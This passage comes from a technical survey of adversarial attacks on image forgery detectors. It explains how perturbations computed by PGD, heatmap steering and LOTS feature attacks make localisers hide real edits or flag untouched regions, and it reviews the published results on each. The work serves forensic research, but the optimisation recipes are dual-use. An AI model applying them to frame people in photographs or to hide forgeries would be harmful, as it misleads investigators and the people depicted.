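# Attacks that make an image manipulation detector flag a region of the attacker's choosing

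## How a detector maps the edited parts of an image

Image manipulation localisation is a branch of digital forensics that tries to show where someone has changed a picture, for instance by pasting in a person or by asking an AI editor to swap one object for another. A localiser scores each pixel or small patch for signs of editing. These scores form a localisation map, which analysts view as a heatmap or cut at a threshold into a black-and-white mask. Most current localisers use neural networks. As with other neural networks, an attacker can compute a change to the pixel values that alters the output but is too faint for people to notice. Most research on this weakness deals with forgers who want a real edit to go unmarked. An attacker can also make the map mark an area of the attacker's choosing, called a false region, whether or not anyone edited it.

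In *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces*, Fang and Stamm (2022) ran three localisers on an unaltered photograph. The heatmaps made little sense, as expected when there are no edits to find. They then chose a target map, the map an attacker wants the localiser to produce, and used a neural network to alter the invisible camera traces in the picture. The localisers now marked the woman at the left of the photograph as spliced, or pasted in from another picture. This is a single illustrated case without a success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

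### From pixels to a mask

A localiser's only input is the image. *MVSS-Net* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) writes this input as x, an image of W × H pixels in three colours, and the output as S(x), a map of the same width and height that gives the probability that each pixel was manipulated. A threshold turns the map into a mask. With a threshold of 0.5, pixels that score above 0.5 become 1 (edited) and all others become 0 (untouched).

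The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. Dong and colleagues argue for a fixed 0.5, because earlier studies had used the test data to help choose their thresholds. An analyst with a real case has no true mask to tune against. *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics* (Boato, De Natale and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests several rules an analyst might follow, such as Otsu's method, which splits the histogram of scores into two groups, or marking a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels. Many tools also reduce the map to one verdict on the whole picture. MVSS-Net uses the map's highest value, so one strongly marked area is enough for it to label the picture manipulated.

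The detector bases its map mostly on traces that people can't see. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) describes the faint regularities that the sensor, the lens, the colour filter over the sensor and the camera's JPEG compression each leave in the pixels. JPEG works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and an object pasted from another JPEG keeps its own block grid, which usually doesn't line up with the grid around it. Noise can also reveal material from another picture, but it doesn't help with a copy-move edit, which duplicates part of the same picture. Cutting and blending leave artefacts along the edge of the edit. Generative editors leave statistical differences too. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the areas edited by Qwen-Image-Edit were duller and darker than their surroundings. Social networks resize and recompress uploads, which alone can remove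 many of these traces. The traces can also be forged, because changes to them can be as hard to see as the traces themselves.

### Two designs, and heatmaps from whole-image classifiers

A segmentation-based localiser is a single network, trained on pictures with known masks, that turns an image into a map of its edited parts. The design comes from semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, sky, dog and so on. A plain segmentation network tends to learn what objects look like rather than what editing looks like, and MVSS-Net counters this with two branches. The edge branch filters its features to pick out contours and is trained to predict the outline of the edited area. The noise branch works on a version of the image with the visible content suppressed. An attention module then merges the two. Training also scores the verdict on the whole picture, so that authentic photographs,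 whose true mask is blank, contribute too.

TruFor starts from a learned fingerprint called Noiseprint++. Guillaro and colleagues trained its extractor on 64 × 64-pixel patches from 24,757 untouched photographs by 1,475 camera models. The training makes the fingerprints of two patches similar if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and a processing history, and different otherwise. Another network uses the fingerprint and the colour image to produce a map of scores showing where the image may have been edited. A parallel decoder estimates how reliable each score is, and a small classifier combines the scores and these estimates into one integrity score for the picture. If the integrity score indicates no forgery, the user should discard the map, because the map of an untouched picture shows only random statistical anomalies. Every step from pixels to map is differentiable, so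 an attacker who has the network can compute how to change each pixel to bring the map closer to a target.

Consistency-based localisers need no examples of forgeries. They extract features from each patch and flag the patches that do not match the rest. In the common pipeline, as Boato and colleagues describe it, a neural network computes the features, a post-processing step condenses them, and a clustering algorithm looks for outliers and produces the heatmap. Noiseprint, which TruFor's fingerprint builds on, uses a noise residual as its features. The residual is similar for patches from the same camera model and position in the image. Noiseprint counts local patterns in the residual and fits a statistical model that splits the patches into two groups. EXIF-SC, which Fang and Stamm call EXIF-Net, uses a network trained to recognise whether two patches come from pictures with the same EXIF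 metadata, the record of camera and settings inside an image file. It then searches for the largest group of patches that are consistent with one another.

Some of these steps, such as the rounding in Noiseprint, have no usable gradient, so an attacker has to manipulate the features that the later steps process. Fang and Stamm point out that the clustering produces two groups even in an authentic picture. Noiseprint's design assumes that the user already believes the picture is forged. The heatmap of an untouched photograph is therefore not blank, and someone planting a false region only has to give the existing response a convincing shape.

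Heatmaps can also come from detectors with no localisation output. A whole-image classifier returns a single score for whether the image is real or fake, and an attribution method estimates how much each area contributed to that score. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, takes the feature maps of a late layer and weights each by the gradient of the score with respect to it. The result looks like a localisation map, but it ranks areas by their influence on the score and is not trained against true masks.

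Kumar, Jain and Kainz (2026), in *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer*, map edits without a localiser or an attribution method. Their method, TRAIL, uses DINO, a general-purpose image encoder, with its weights unchanged. TRAIL slightly weakens the fine detail across the whole image, runs the image through the encoder before and after this change, and measures how much the encoding of each patch differs. The difference tends to be larger for edited patches. The resulting map is coarse, a grid of 28 × 28 patches.

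### Scoring a map

Suppose an image has ten pixels, three of them edited. A localiser gives the edited pixels scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the untouched ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the mask covers two edited pixels and one untouched pixel, and misses the third edited pixel. Precision, the share of marked pixels that are edited, is 2/3. Recall, the share of edited pixels that are marked, is also 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pixels that are both marked and edited, divided by the number that are marked, edited or both, which is 2/4, or 0.5.

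AUC, the area under the ROC curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen edited pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. In the example, 19 of the 21 possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.90. If all ten scores were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.90, but F1 and IoU would fall to zero because no pixel would reach the 0.5 threshold. Kumar and colleagues report a similar gap on one set of AI-made splices, where TRAIL has an AUC of 0.81 but a Dice score (another name for F1) of 0.21. Wu and colleagues add that large untouched backgrounds dominate both AUC and plain accuracy, so either can be high even when the mask is poor.

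F1 is useless on an authentic picture because the true mask is blank and no marked pixel can be right. *SARIF* (2026), which presents a localiser of that name, instead counts every marked pixel in such a picture as a false positive. Measuring a planted region requires the attacker's target map. Boato and colleagues compute F1 and AUC against both the true mask and the target map. A high score against the target map means that the attacker controls where the marks go.

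### What attackers know and what they want

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the pixel values of an image x, computed so that a model gives a wrong output for the altered image x′ = x + δ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states the usual limit on its size, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. When p = ∞, a common choice, no pixel value may change by more than ε. In one comparison, Fang and Stamm set this cap at 3 on a 0 to 255 scale. Their own attack has no fixed ε. It limits distortion with a penalty during training, and they check the result by PSNR, a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match. The attacked images average above 40 decibels, and Fang and Stamm consider differences at that level difficult or impossible to see.

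A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and any defence around it. A gray-box attacker knows part of it. Boato and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who has the feature extractor but knows nothing about the post-processing, clustering or threshold. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and look at the outputs. Fang and Stamm use "zero knowledge" only for an attacker without even that access, who must compute the perturbation on one model and hope that it transfers to another.

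Attackers also differ in the map they want. In a hiding attack the target map is blank, which *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (2025) represents as a mask of all zeros, and the forged picture passes as authentic. An attacker may instead scatter marks all over the map so that no one can tell where the real edit is. Planting a false region is more demanding, because the marks have to appear in one chosen area and nowhere else. An attack can also combine planting with hiding. The one by Boato and colleagues starts from a picture with a real edit, clears that edit from the map and marks another spot.

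A fall in F1 against the true mask is consistent with all of these outcomes. Fang and Stamm tested Forensic Similarity Graph, a consistency-based tool, on a standard set of spliced photographs. A gradient attack on the pixels and their own hiding attack each cut its F1 from 0.90 to 0.58. The tool also classifies the whole picture as real or fake, and its score on that task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.71 after the gradient attack and 0.46 after the hiding attack. Fang and Stamm explain that gradient attacks which lower the localisation score tend to do so by making patches look inconsistent at random, so the picture still looks fake. Neither the F1 nor the whole-picture score shows whether the attacker could have made the tool flag one particular person.

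### Accuracy on AI-edited pictures in 2026

A localiser's accuracy before any attack now depends heavily on the kind of edit. Wu and colleagues collected 231,000 pictures from four editors that follow written instructions, then trained eight models on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published localisers on pictures in which an AI model had repainted a selected area. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published localisers on matched pairs of edits, in which an editor replaced the same object once with something ordinary and once with something absurd. Kumar and colleagues tested TRAIL on 80 AI-edited pictures from an older collection, CocoGlide.

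| Source | Kind of edit | Localiser | Trained on such edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Written instruction | SegFormer | Yes | F1 0.87, IoU 0.77 |
| Wu and colleagues | Written instruction | PSCC-Net | Yes | F1 0.76, IoU 0.62 |
| Mareen and colleagues | Repainted area spliced into the original | CAT-Net | No | F1 0.89 |
| Mareen and colleagues | Same | TruFor | No | F1 0.75 |
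| Mareen and colleagues | Same | MVSS-Net++ | No | F1 0.08 |
| Mareen and colleagues | Whole picture regenerated | TruFor | No | F1 0.14 |
| Mareen and colleagues | Same | CAT-Net | No | F1 0.02 |
| Mareen and colleagues | Same | MMFusion | Yes | F1 0.74 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Ordinary-looking replacement, COCO photographs | TruFor | No | IoU 0.07 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Same, ImageNet photographs | FMAE | No | IoU 0.27 |
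| Kumar and colleagues | CocoGlide | TRAIL | Settings only | AUC 0.90, F1 0.62 |

CAT-Net's score fell from 0.89 to 0.02 because of how the editor saves the image. Some editors paste the repainted area back into the original file, which leaves the camera and compression traces intact everywhere else. Others regenerate the whole image, so every pixel carries the generator's traces and there is no break in JPEG compression for CAT-Net to detect. Retraining helps a lot, as MMFusion's 0.74 shows, but it helps less with editors missing from the training data. Every model that Wu and colleagues trained on a single editor lost much of its accuracy on the others.

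TruFor's map already misses most of the edit in a regenerated picture, so an attacker who wants to hide the edit has little left to do. The same low score does not protect against an attack that makes the detector flag a false region. That attack needs a network whose output responds to small changes in the pixels, and a network can respond to such changes even when it misses real edits.

The results of Zhuang and colleagues suggest that localisers respond partly to how strange an edit looks. Average IoU was lower on the ordinary-looking edit than on the absurd one in 26 of 27 comparisons. Scores on the absurd edits were also low, and on the COCO photographs TruFor scored 0.094 on them, against 0.070 on the ordinary ones.

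## Forcing a chosen map by following the detector's gradient

A segmentation-based localiser is differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can search for the small pixel changes that bring the map closest to a chosen target. Training a network uses the same kind of search but adjusts the weights instead of the pixels.

### The target map as an optimisation problem

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack on Image Tampering Localization*, state the problem in a general form. Let f be the localiser and x the picture, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The target map T is 1 wherever the attacker wants a mark and 0 elsewhere. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that brings f(x + δ) close to T, while keeping the distortion below a fixed bound and every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1. These conditions don't involve the true mask, so the formulation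 applies to forged and authentic pictures alike.

The usual measure of closeness is cross-entropy, computed pixel by pixel. If the localiser gives pixel i a probability pᵢ of having been edited, the loss for that pixel is −log pᵢ where T has a mark and −log(1 − pᵢ) where it has none. A pixel that scores 0.02 adds 3.9 to the loss if the attacker wants a mark there, and only 0.02 if not. The whole problem is then:

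minimise over δ: L = −Σᵢ [Tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where pᵢ = f(x + δ)ᵢ

subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses this objective against networks that label street scenes. It averages the loss over the pixels instead of summing it, which doesn't change the best δ.

The derivative of this loss with respect to a pixel's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, is pᵢ − Tᵢ. A pixel at 0.02 that should be marked contributes −0.98, which pushes its logit strongly upwards, while a pixel at 0.02 that should stay blank contributes only 0.02. Each pixel therefore contributes more the further it is from its target, but pixels that are already right still contribute a little.

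### One iteration, and the version with a penalty

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the capped problem in small steps. In each iteration, the attacker runs the current picture x + δ through the localiser and computes L. Backpropagation gives the derivative of L with respect to every pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves the pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers L. If an entry of δ now exceeds ε in size, the attacker cuts it back to ε, which is the projection in the method's name. Pixel values outside the valid range go back to the nearest valid value. In symbols, apart from that last correction:

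δ ← clip_ε(δ − α · sign(∇ₓL))

The next iteration recomputes the gradient at the new picture. Metzen and colleagues start from δ = 0 and run 60 iterations with α = 1 and ε = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They judge that people notice noise of that strength only on closer inspection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead takes a single step of size ε.

Keeping only the sign makes sense because the cap applies to each pixel value separately. A value with a small derivative can change as much as one with a large derivative, so the attack should use the full allowance for both.

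Wang and colleagues replace the cap with a penalty. They minimise λ‖δ‖₂ + L, where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared changes and λ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. They run Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, for 30 iterations, and the only projection keeps the picture valid. They chose λ by trial to find the strongest attack that kept the PSNR above 34 decibels. The penalty lets the perturbation concentrate where it has the most effect, but it does not guarantee a limit on how much any single pixel changes.

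Both versions repeat the search for every picture. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) instead train a second network that takes a picture and outputs, in one pass, a perturbation scaled to fit the cap. Training takes a lot of computation, but each attack then takes a fraction of a second.

### A worked example with a single output

Suppose one output of a localiser has a logit of −4, which is a probability of 0.018. It depends on 30,000 input values, a patch of 100 × 100 pixels in three colours. The derivative of the logit with respect to each value is 0.05 in size, positive for some and negative for others. The attacker may change each value by 2/255, or two brightness levels. If the gradient stayed constant, moving every value in the direction that raises the logit would shift it by

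30,000 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

The logit would go from −4 to +7.8 and the probability from 0.018 to 0.9996. Even a change of one level would be enough, since it would bring the logit to +1.9. The attack works because thousands of tiny changes all push the logit in the same direction. If each value instead moved two levels up or down at random with equal probability, the contributions would mostly cancel and the logit would typically shift by only about 0.07.

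Real networks depart from this estimate, mainly because the gradient changes as the pixels change. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, and the gradient changes whenever one of these units switches on or off. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) describe the effect geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All the inputs that give a classifier the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface curves sharply, a short move along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. A single long step can therefore overshoot or continue in a direction that no longer helps. Poursaeed and colleagues criticize FGSM for this problem, and PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step because of it.

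The figure of 0.05 is also invented. Real derivatives vary greatly from pixel to pixel, and the possible shift depends on the sum of their sizes. Pixel values already at black or white can change in only one direction. Above all, the attacker has to control a whole map, and a change that helps one output may worsen another.

### How freely the attacker can choose the map

The objective uses T only as a list of zeros and ones, and its gradient exists for any such list, so T doesn't have to follow the outline of an object or lie near a real edit. Only experiments can show whether a network's output can match an arbitrary T, and the clearest measurements come from street scenes.

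Metzen and colleagues took the label map of one arbitrary picture in Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and made it the target for all the others. The target assigns each pixel one of 19 labels, such as road or building. They computed a single perturbation to add to every picture and tested it on pictures not used to compute it. Poursaeed and colleagues used the same target and the same early segmentation network, FCN-8s, but also generated a separate perturbation for each picture. The table gives the share of pixels that the network gave the target label, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale.

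| Source | Perturbation | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | One for all pictures | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | One for all pictures | – | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | One for each picture | – | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

Some of this agreement probably exists before any attack, because photographs taken from a car tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. But the rise from 61% to 96% as ε grows must come from the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) moves even further from natural shapes by drawing a random wrong label for every pixel. It aims to make as many predictions as possible wrong, though, rather than to reproduce the random pattern exactly.

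Forgery localisers may follow a target as readily, but this is an inference. Many of them are adapted from segmentation networks, and they assign each pixel one of two labels instead of one of 19. They also respond to traces too faint to see, so a faint perturbation should affect them strongly. But MVSS-Net and similar designs process the noise separately from the visible content, so an attacker has to shift the combined result of both branches.

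The attacker should lose control of the detector's map first where the target map changes abruptly. Each output in the map depends on a wide patch of the image, its receptive field, and those of neighbouring outputs largely overlap. Metzen and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore cannot choose the perturbation for each output independently, and that two outputs may need opposite changes to the same pixel.

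The worked example shows how much this could limit the attacker. Suppose a second output also has a logit of −4 and depends on a patch of the same size ten pixels to the right. The two patches share 27,000 values. In the worst case for the attacker, each shared value affects both logits identically, so only the 3,000 values unique to each patch can separate them, and these shift each logit by at most 1.2. If T has a mark at one output and none at the other, the attacker can use the shared values to bring both logits to 0 and then push them apart to +1.2 and −1.2, which gives scores of 0.76 and 0.24. For outputs one pixel apart, the same calculation gives 0.53 and 0.47. A real network weights the shared values differently for each output, which makes the logits easier to separate. Even so, a false region is likely to have soft edges. Thin lines, small holes and fine patterns are likely to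 be the hardest targets, and a compact blob should be the easiest.

Small regions are also harder to force because they contribute little to the summed loss. Suppose the localiser gives every pixel of an authentic 512 × 512 image a score of 0.02, and the target map marks a single region of 40 × 40 pixels. The 1,600 pixels inside the region would each contribute 0.98 to the total gradient magnitude at the logits, or 1,568 together. The 260,544 pixels outside would each contribute 0.02, or 5,211 together. More than three quarters of the total would therefore go towards lowering scores that are already low.

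Metzen and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment that tried to hide pedestrians and leave the rest of the label map unchanged. With the plain loss, their perturbation hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. Giving the pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and the background 0.0001 raised the hidden share to 92% but lowered the preserved share to 86%. They also set the loss to zero for any pixel that already has its target label with a confidence above 0.75. In the example with the 40 × 40 mark, that rule would remove the background from the calculation until the attack began to disturb it.

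These percentages come from a single perturbation applied to pictures it was not computed on. Perturbations computed for individual pictures achieved both goals almost perfectly. An attacker planting a false region usually has one picture to attack, so the weight of a small region is probably a minor problem that they can correct. The overlap between receptive fields is harder to avoid because it is part of the network.

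### What the tests on forgery localisers measured

Wang and colleagues formulate the problem for any target map, but their optimisation experiments all use a blank one. They attacked three localisers, MVSS-Net, PSCC-Net and OSN, with full knowledge of each. OSN's developers built it to cope with the compression that online social networks apply. On CASIAv1, a set of 920 forged pictures, F1 against the true mask fell from 0.51 to 0.05 for OSN, from 0.45 to 0.03 for MVSS-Net and from 0.46 to 0.13 for PSCC-Net. On four other datasets, the attack reduced OSN's F1 to between 0.01 and 0.12.

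The attacked CASIAv1 pictures had a PSNR of about 35 decibels, meaning a typical change of about four brightness levels out of 255. Fang and Stamm's pictures exceed 40 decibels, meaning a typical change of under three levels. Ordinary processing also hides edits, but it degrades the picture more. Compressing the CASIAv1 pictures as JPEGs at quality 55 reduced OSN's F1 to 0.26 and gave a PSNR of 30 decibels. Applying a median filter before the same compression reduced F1 to 0.18 and PSNR to 26 decibels, and the pictures were visibly worse. Wang and colleagues spread the perturbation over the whole picture because a change confined to the edited area might create a new inconsistency at its border. The perturbations also weakened some localisers they had not been computed on, though unevenly.

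This is strong evidence that an attacker can hide a manipulated region, but only indirect evidence that an attacker can plant a false one. With a blank target map, the attack only has to lower the detector's outputs or keep them low. Planting a false region also requires high outputs just inside its border and low outputs just outside, even though outputs on both sides depend on some of the same pixels.

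Wang and colleagues also tested FGSM, which they used to raise the loss against the true mask instead of lowering the loss against a target map. This pushes edited pixels towards blank and untouched pixels towards marked, so the implied target is the true mask with black and white swapped. *Evading Detection Actively* (Zhuo, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes this reversal as a common defect of conventional attacks on localisers, since an expert can still recognise the forged area in the reversed mask. The paper's own method, SEAR, trains a network to alter mainly the edited area and aims for a blank map, so it is another hiding attack. The reversal does suggest that a gradient attack can raise the scores of untouched pixels over large areas, but this kind of attack is not designed to restrict the marks to one chosen place.

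*Frequency-aware GAN for Adversarial Manipulation Generation* (Zhu, Osada and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to planting a region of the attacker's choosing. It attacks authentic photographs as well as forged ones. The attack first runs the picture through the localiser and uses the highest value in the map to classify the picture as manipulated or authentic. If it is classified as manipulated, the target is a blank map; if authentic, the target is one region picked at random from a watershed segmentation, which divides a picture into areas along its visible edges. The loss is based on Dice (F1) instead of cross-entropy. Dice measures overlap relative to the size of the regions, so it should keep a large background from outweighing a small target.

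They used this loss with FGSM, with PGD at ε = 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255) and with two generator networks, one of them their own. The targets were MVSS-Net, ManTra-Net and a plain segmentation network. PGD took about 20 seconds per picture and left visible noise, with a PSNR of 30 decibels against MVSS-Net. Their own generator, which takes the picture's fine detail as an extra input to preserve it, took 0.01 seconds and reached 40 decibels. On the largest dataset, DEFACTO, its success rate was about 60% against all three targets, slightly above PGD's 57% to 59%.

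These rates are limited evidence about false regions because of how success is defined. An attack on a forged picture succeeds if no pixel remains marked, and an attack on an authentic picture succeeds if any part of it ends up marked, even outside the target region. Zhu and colleagues also pool the two kinds of picture into one rate. Forged pictures make up 76% of their DEFACTO sample, so successes at hiding forgeries alone could account for the whole 60%.

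Another collection, COVER, gives a firmer lower bound. It pairs 100 forgeries with their originals, and the success rate against MVSS-Net was 62%. If the test half was also evenly split between forgeries and originals, even an attack that hid every forgery must have produced marks on about a quarter of the originals to reach that rate.

The choice of target also lowers the success rate. If the localiser had missed a forgery, the procedure tries to make it flag a region in that picture. If it had wrongly flagged an authentic picture, the procedure tries to clear the map. In both cases the attack counts as a failure even when it works perfectly. The success rate therefore cannot rise much above the localiser's original accuracy on whole pictures, which may be why such different attacks all end up near 60%.

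Wang and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues tested attacks that hide edits. Zhu and colleagues also put marks on authentic photographs but did not check where the marks fell. Boato and colleagues measured how well the output matched a target map, but they attacked the patch features of consistency-based tools. No published test appears to measure how closely the map of a segmentation-based localiser can be made to match an arbitrary target. Such a test would start from authentic photographs, vary the size, shape and position of T, and report F1 against T along with the share of marks that fall outside it. Given the street-scene results, a white-box attacker can probably make most current localisers flag a chosen compact region of moderate size, but this is an inference.

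### Steering a heatmap while the verdict stays fixed

Whole-image classifiers present a different target, because their heatmaps come from an attribution method and the verdict comes from the classifier itself. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can change one without the other. Let g(x) be the classifier's output, h(x) the heatmap and hᵗ the heatmap that the attacker wants. They search for a picture x′ close to x that minimises

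‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term draws the heatmap towards the target. The second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them.

Many heatmaps are themselves gradients, so changing them by gradient descent requires second derivatives. This is an obstacle in ReLU networks because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they compute the perturbation, then check the finished image on the original network.

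"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard object classifier, using 100 randomly chosen pictures for each method. The target for each picture was the heatmap of another picture. In one example, a photograph of a dog was altered to produce the heatmap of a cat. After a few thousand iterations, the heatmaps closely resembled their targets and the changes to the pictures were hard to see. The predicted class stayed the same in every case, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. In the paper's opening illustration, the target heatmap is a line of text saying that the explanation was manipulated, which suggests that the target does not have to come from a real heatmap.

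Curvature makes this possible. A picture has many thousands of pixel values and the classifier outputs far fewer numbers, so many small changes leave the output the same. These changes move the picture along a surface of equal output, and the gradient turns as the surface curves. For a smoothed network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the normalised gradient map can change by no more than the surface's largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it. Heavier smoothing lowers this limit, so they propose computing heatmaps on a smoothed copy of the network. Doing so recovered much of the original heatmap and made manipulation considerably harder, even when the attack targeted the smoothed copy.

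In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) tested Grad-CAM, which was not among the six methods, because their defence uses it to find adversarial stickers in a scene. They minimised the difference between the image's Grad-CAM heatmap and a target heatmap, again on VGG-16. Noise spread over the whole picture produced a heatmap that looked identical to the target. The paper shows one example, with no cap on the noise and no loss term to keep the verdict fixed, so it is weaker evidence than the six-method test.

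Chou and colleagues then confined the noise to the top left corner and tried to produce a hot spot at the bottom right, but the hot spot stayed near the noise. This was reassuring for their purpose, because an attacker who places a sticker in front of a camera controls only a small part of the picture. This limit doesn't protect a forensic analyst, because an attacker who submits an image file can change every pixel.

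Both experiments used object classifiers, so it is an inference that the attack would also work on real-or-fake detectors. If it does, a detector could correctly call an edited picture fake while its heatmap highlighted a person the editor never touched. An analyst who compared the scores from before and after the attack would find nothing unusual. With an authentic picture, the attacker would also have to change the verdict by replacing g(x) in the second term with the output for "fake". TruFor produces a true localisation map, but attacking it would require a similar two-part loss, because the attacker would need to raise its integrity score as well as shape the map.

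### Reconstruction-based detectors in 2026

The street-scene and heatmap experiments used networks that are now old, and a newer kind of detector might be harder to attack. Reconstruction-based detectors pass a picture through part or all of an image generator and measure how much the output differs from the original. The difference tends to be smaller for generated pictures than for photographs. These detectors classify the whole picture, so attacks on them don't directly show whether an attacker can force a chosen map, but they do test whether newer detectors are still vulnerable to white-box attacks.

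Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three of these detectors. DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn the picture into noise and back, then feeds the pixel errors to a classifier. LaRE² measures the error of a single denoising step on a compressed version of the picture. AEROBLADE uses only the autoencoder, the part of the generator that compresses and decompresses pictures. They tested each detector on four sets, each containing 5,000 photographs and 5,000 pictures from a single generator. After 100 steps of an adaptive form of PGD at ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0% in all cases.

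On a balanced set, accuracy can fall that far only if the detector labels almost every photograph as generated and almost every generated picture as real. The attack therefore works in both directions. Making the detector call an authentic photograph fake is the whole-image equivalent of making it flag an unaltered region.

DIRE's long chain of steps did not protect it. Ordinary backpropagation would need an impractical amount of memory because it stores every intermediate state. Jiang and colleagues instead obtained the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the chain, which uses the same amount of memory however many steps there are. They attribute DIRE's weakness to the faintness of the signal it relies on. The perturbation altered DIRE's error features by about 90% of their original size, leaving almost none of the original evidence. Forgery localisers also rely on faint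 traces, so the same reasoning may apply to them.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that have no trained classifier and compare the reconstruction error directly between pictures. They tested AEROBLADE and two later designs, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs. One version of the attack pushes the compressed form of the picture away from the original, and the other increases the reconstruction error itself. With 20 iterations, an ε of 3/255 or 4/255 was generally enough to lower the AUC to 0.5 or below, which is no better than guessing. RDD, the newest of the three, was slightly more resistant.

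Demchenko and colleagues perturbed only the generated pictures, so their results concern hiding them from detection. They also show that a white-box attack may require only the autoencoder of the generator that made the picture, not the detector itself. Anyone can download the autoencoder for open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux.

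## Planting a false region by altering patch features

Noiseprint and EXIF-SC, the consistency-based localisers described earlier, have no usable gradient from the map back to the pixels, but the network that extracts features from each patch does have one. *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization* (Rozsa, Zhong and Boult, 2020) uses that gradient to hide splices by altering the features so that the later steps produce a misleading map. Boato and colleagues extended the method to plant a false region and measured how closely the resulting map matches the target.

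### Where the gradient stops

EXIF-SC, described in *Fighting Fake News* (Huh, Liu and colleagues, 2018), compares patches in pairs. It samples overlapping patches of 128 × 128 pixels, 25 along the image's longer side, so a 4:3 picture gives 25 × 18 = 450 patches. A network turns each patch into 4,096 numbers, its features. For every pair of patches, further layers estimate the probability that the two share each of 80 EXIF attributes and three kinds of later processing (recompression, blurring and resizing). A small network combines these 83 estimates into one consistency score. The scores give each patch a map of its consistency with all the others. Mean shift then finds the most common pattern among these maps, which the tool outputs as the heatmap.

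Everything up to the consistency scores is differentiable, so an attacker could target the scores directly. Fang and Stamm tried this by altering every patch until the network scored it as consistent with one reference patch. On the Columbia dataset, which has 180 simple splices, PGD lowered EXIF-SC's F1 from 0.91 to 0.71, but another standard gradient attack, Carlini-Wagner, had no effect. After PGD, EXIF-SC still distinguished spliced pictures from authentic ones with an AUC of 0.90.

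The break in Noiseprint is harder to get around. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) passes its noise residual, which is as large as the picture, to a clustering procedure from an older tool, *Splicebuster* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva). The procedure rounds the residual to a few levels and describes each part of the picture by how often each combination of levels occurs in groups of four pixels. The expectation-maximisation algorithm then fits one statistical model to the genuine part and another to the spliced part.

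The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so backpropagation through it gives no useful gradient. The fitting is also an obstacle because both models are fitted to the image itself, so changing one patch also changes the standard for judging all the others. An attacker might replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for ReLU units. Rozsa and colleagues chose a simpler method that ignores the later steps.

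### Hiding a splice with one feature target

The method comes from face recognition. Many face recognition systems discard the last layer of a network and compare the features of two photographs by distance, so an attack on the network's final output doesn't apply to them. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) instead altered a photograph until its features resembled those of another person. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), accepts any feature vector as the target. The systems that compared features were easier to fool than the complete network.

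Rozsa and colleagues hide a splice by applying LOTS to all the patches of a picture at once. They average the features of the patches that lie wholly in the unedited part and use this average as the target. They then move the features of every patch, edited or not, towards it. If all patches end up with similar features, the clustering has no meaningful difference to detect.

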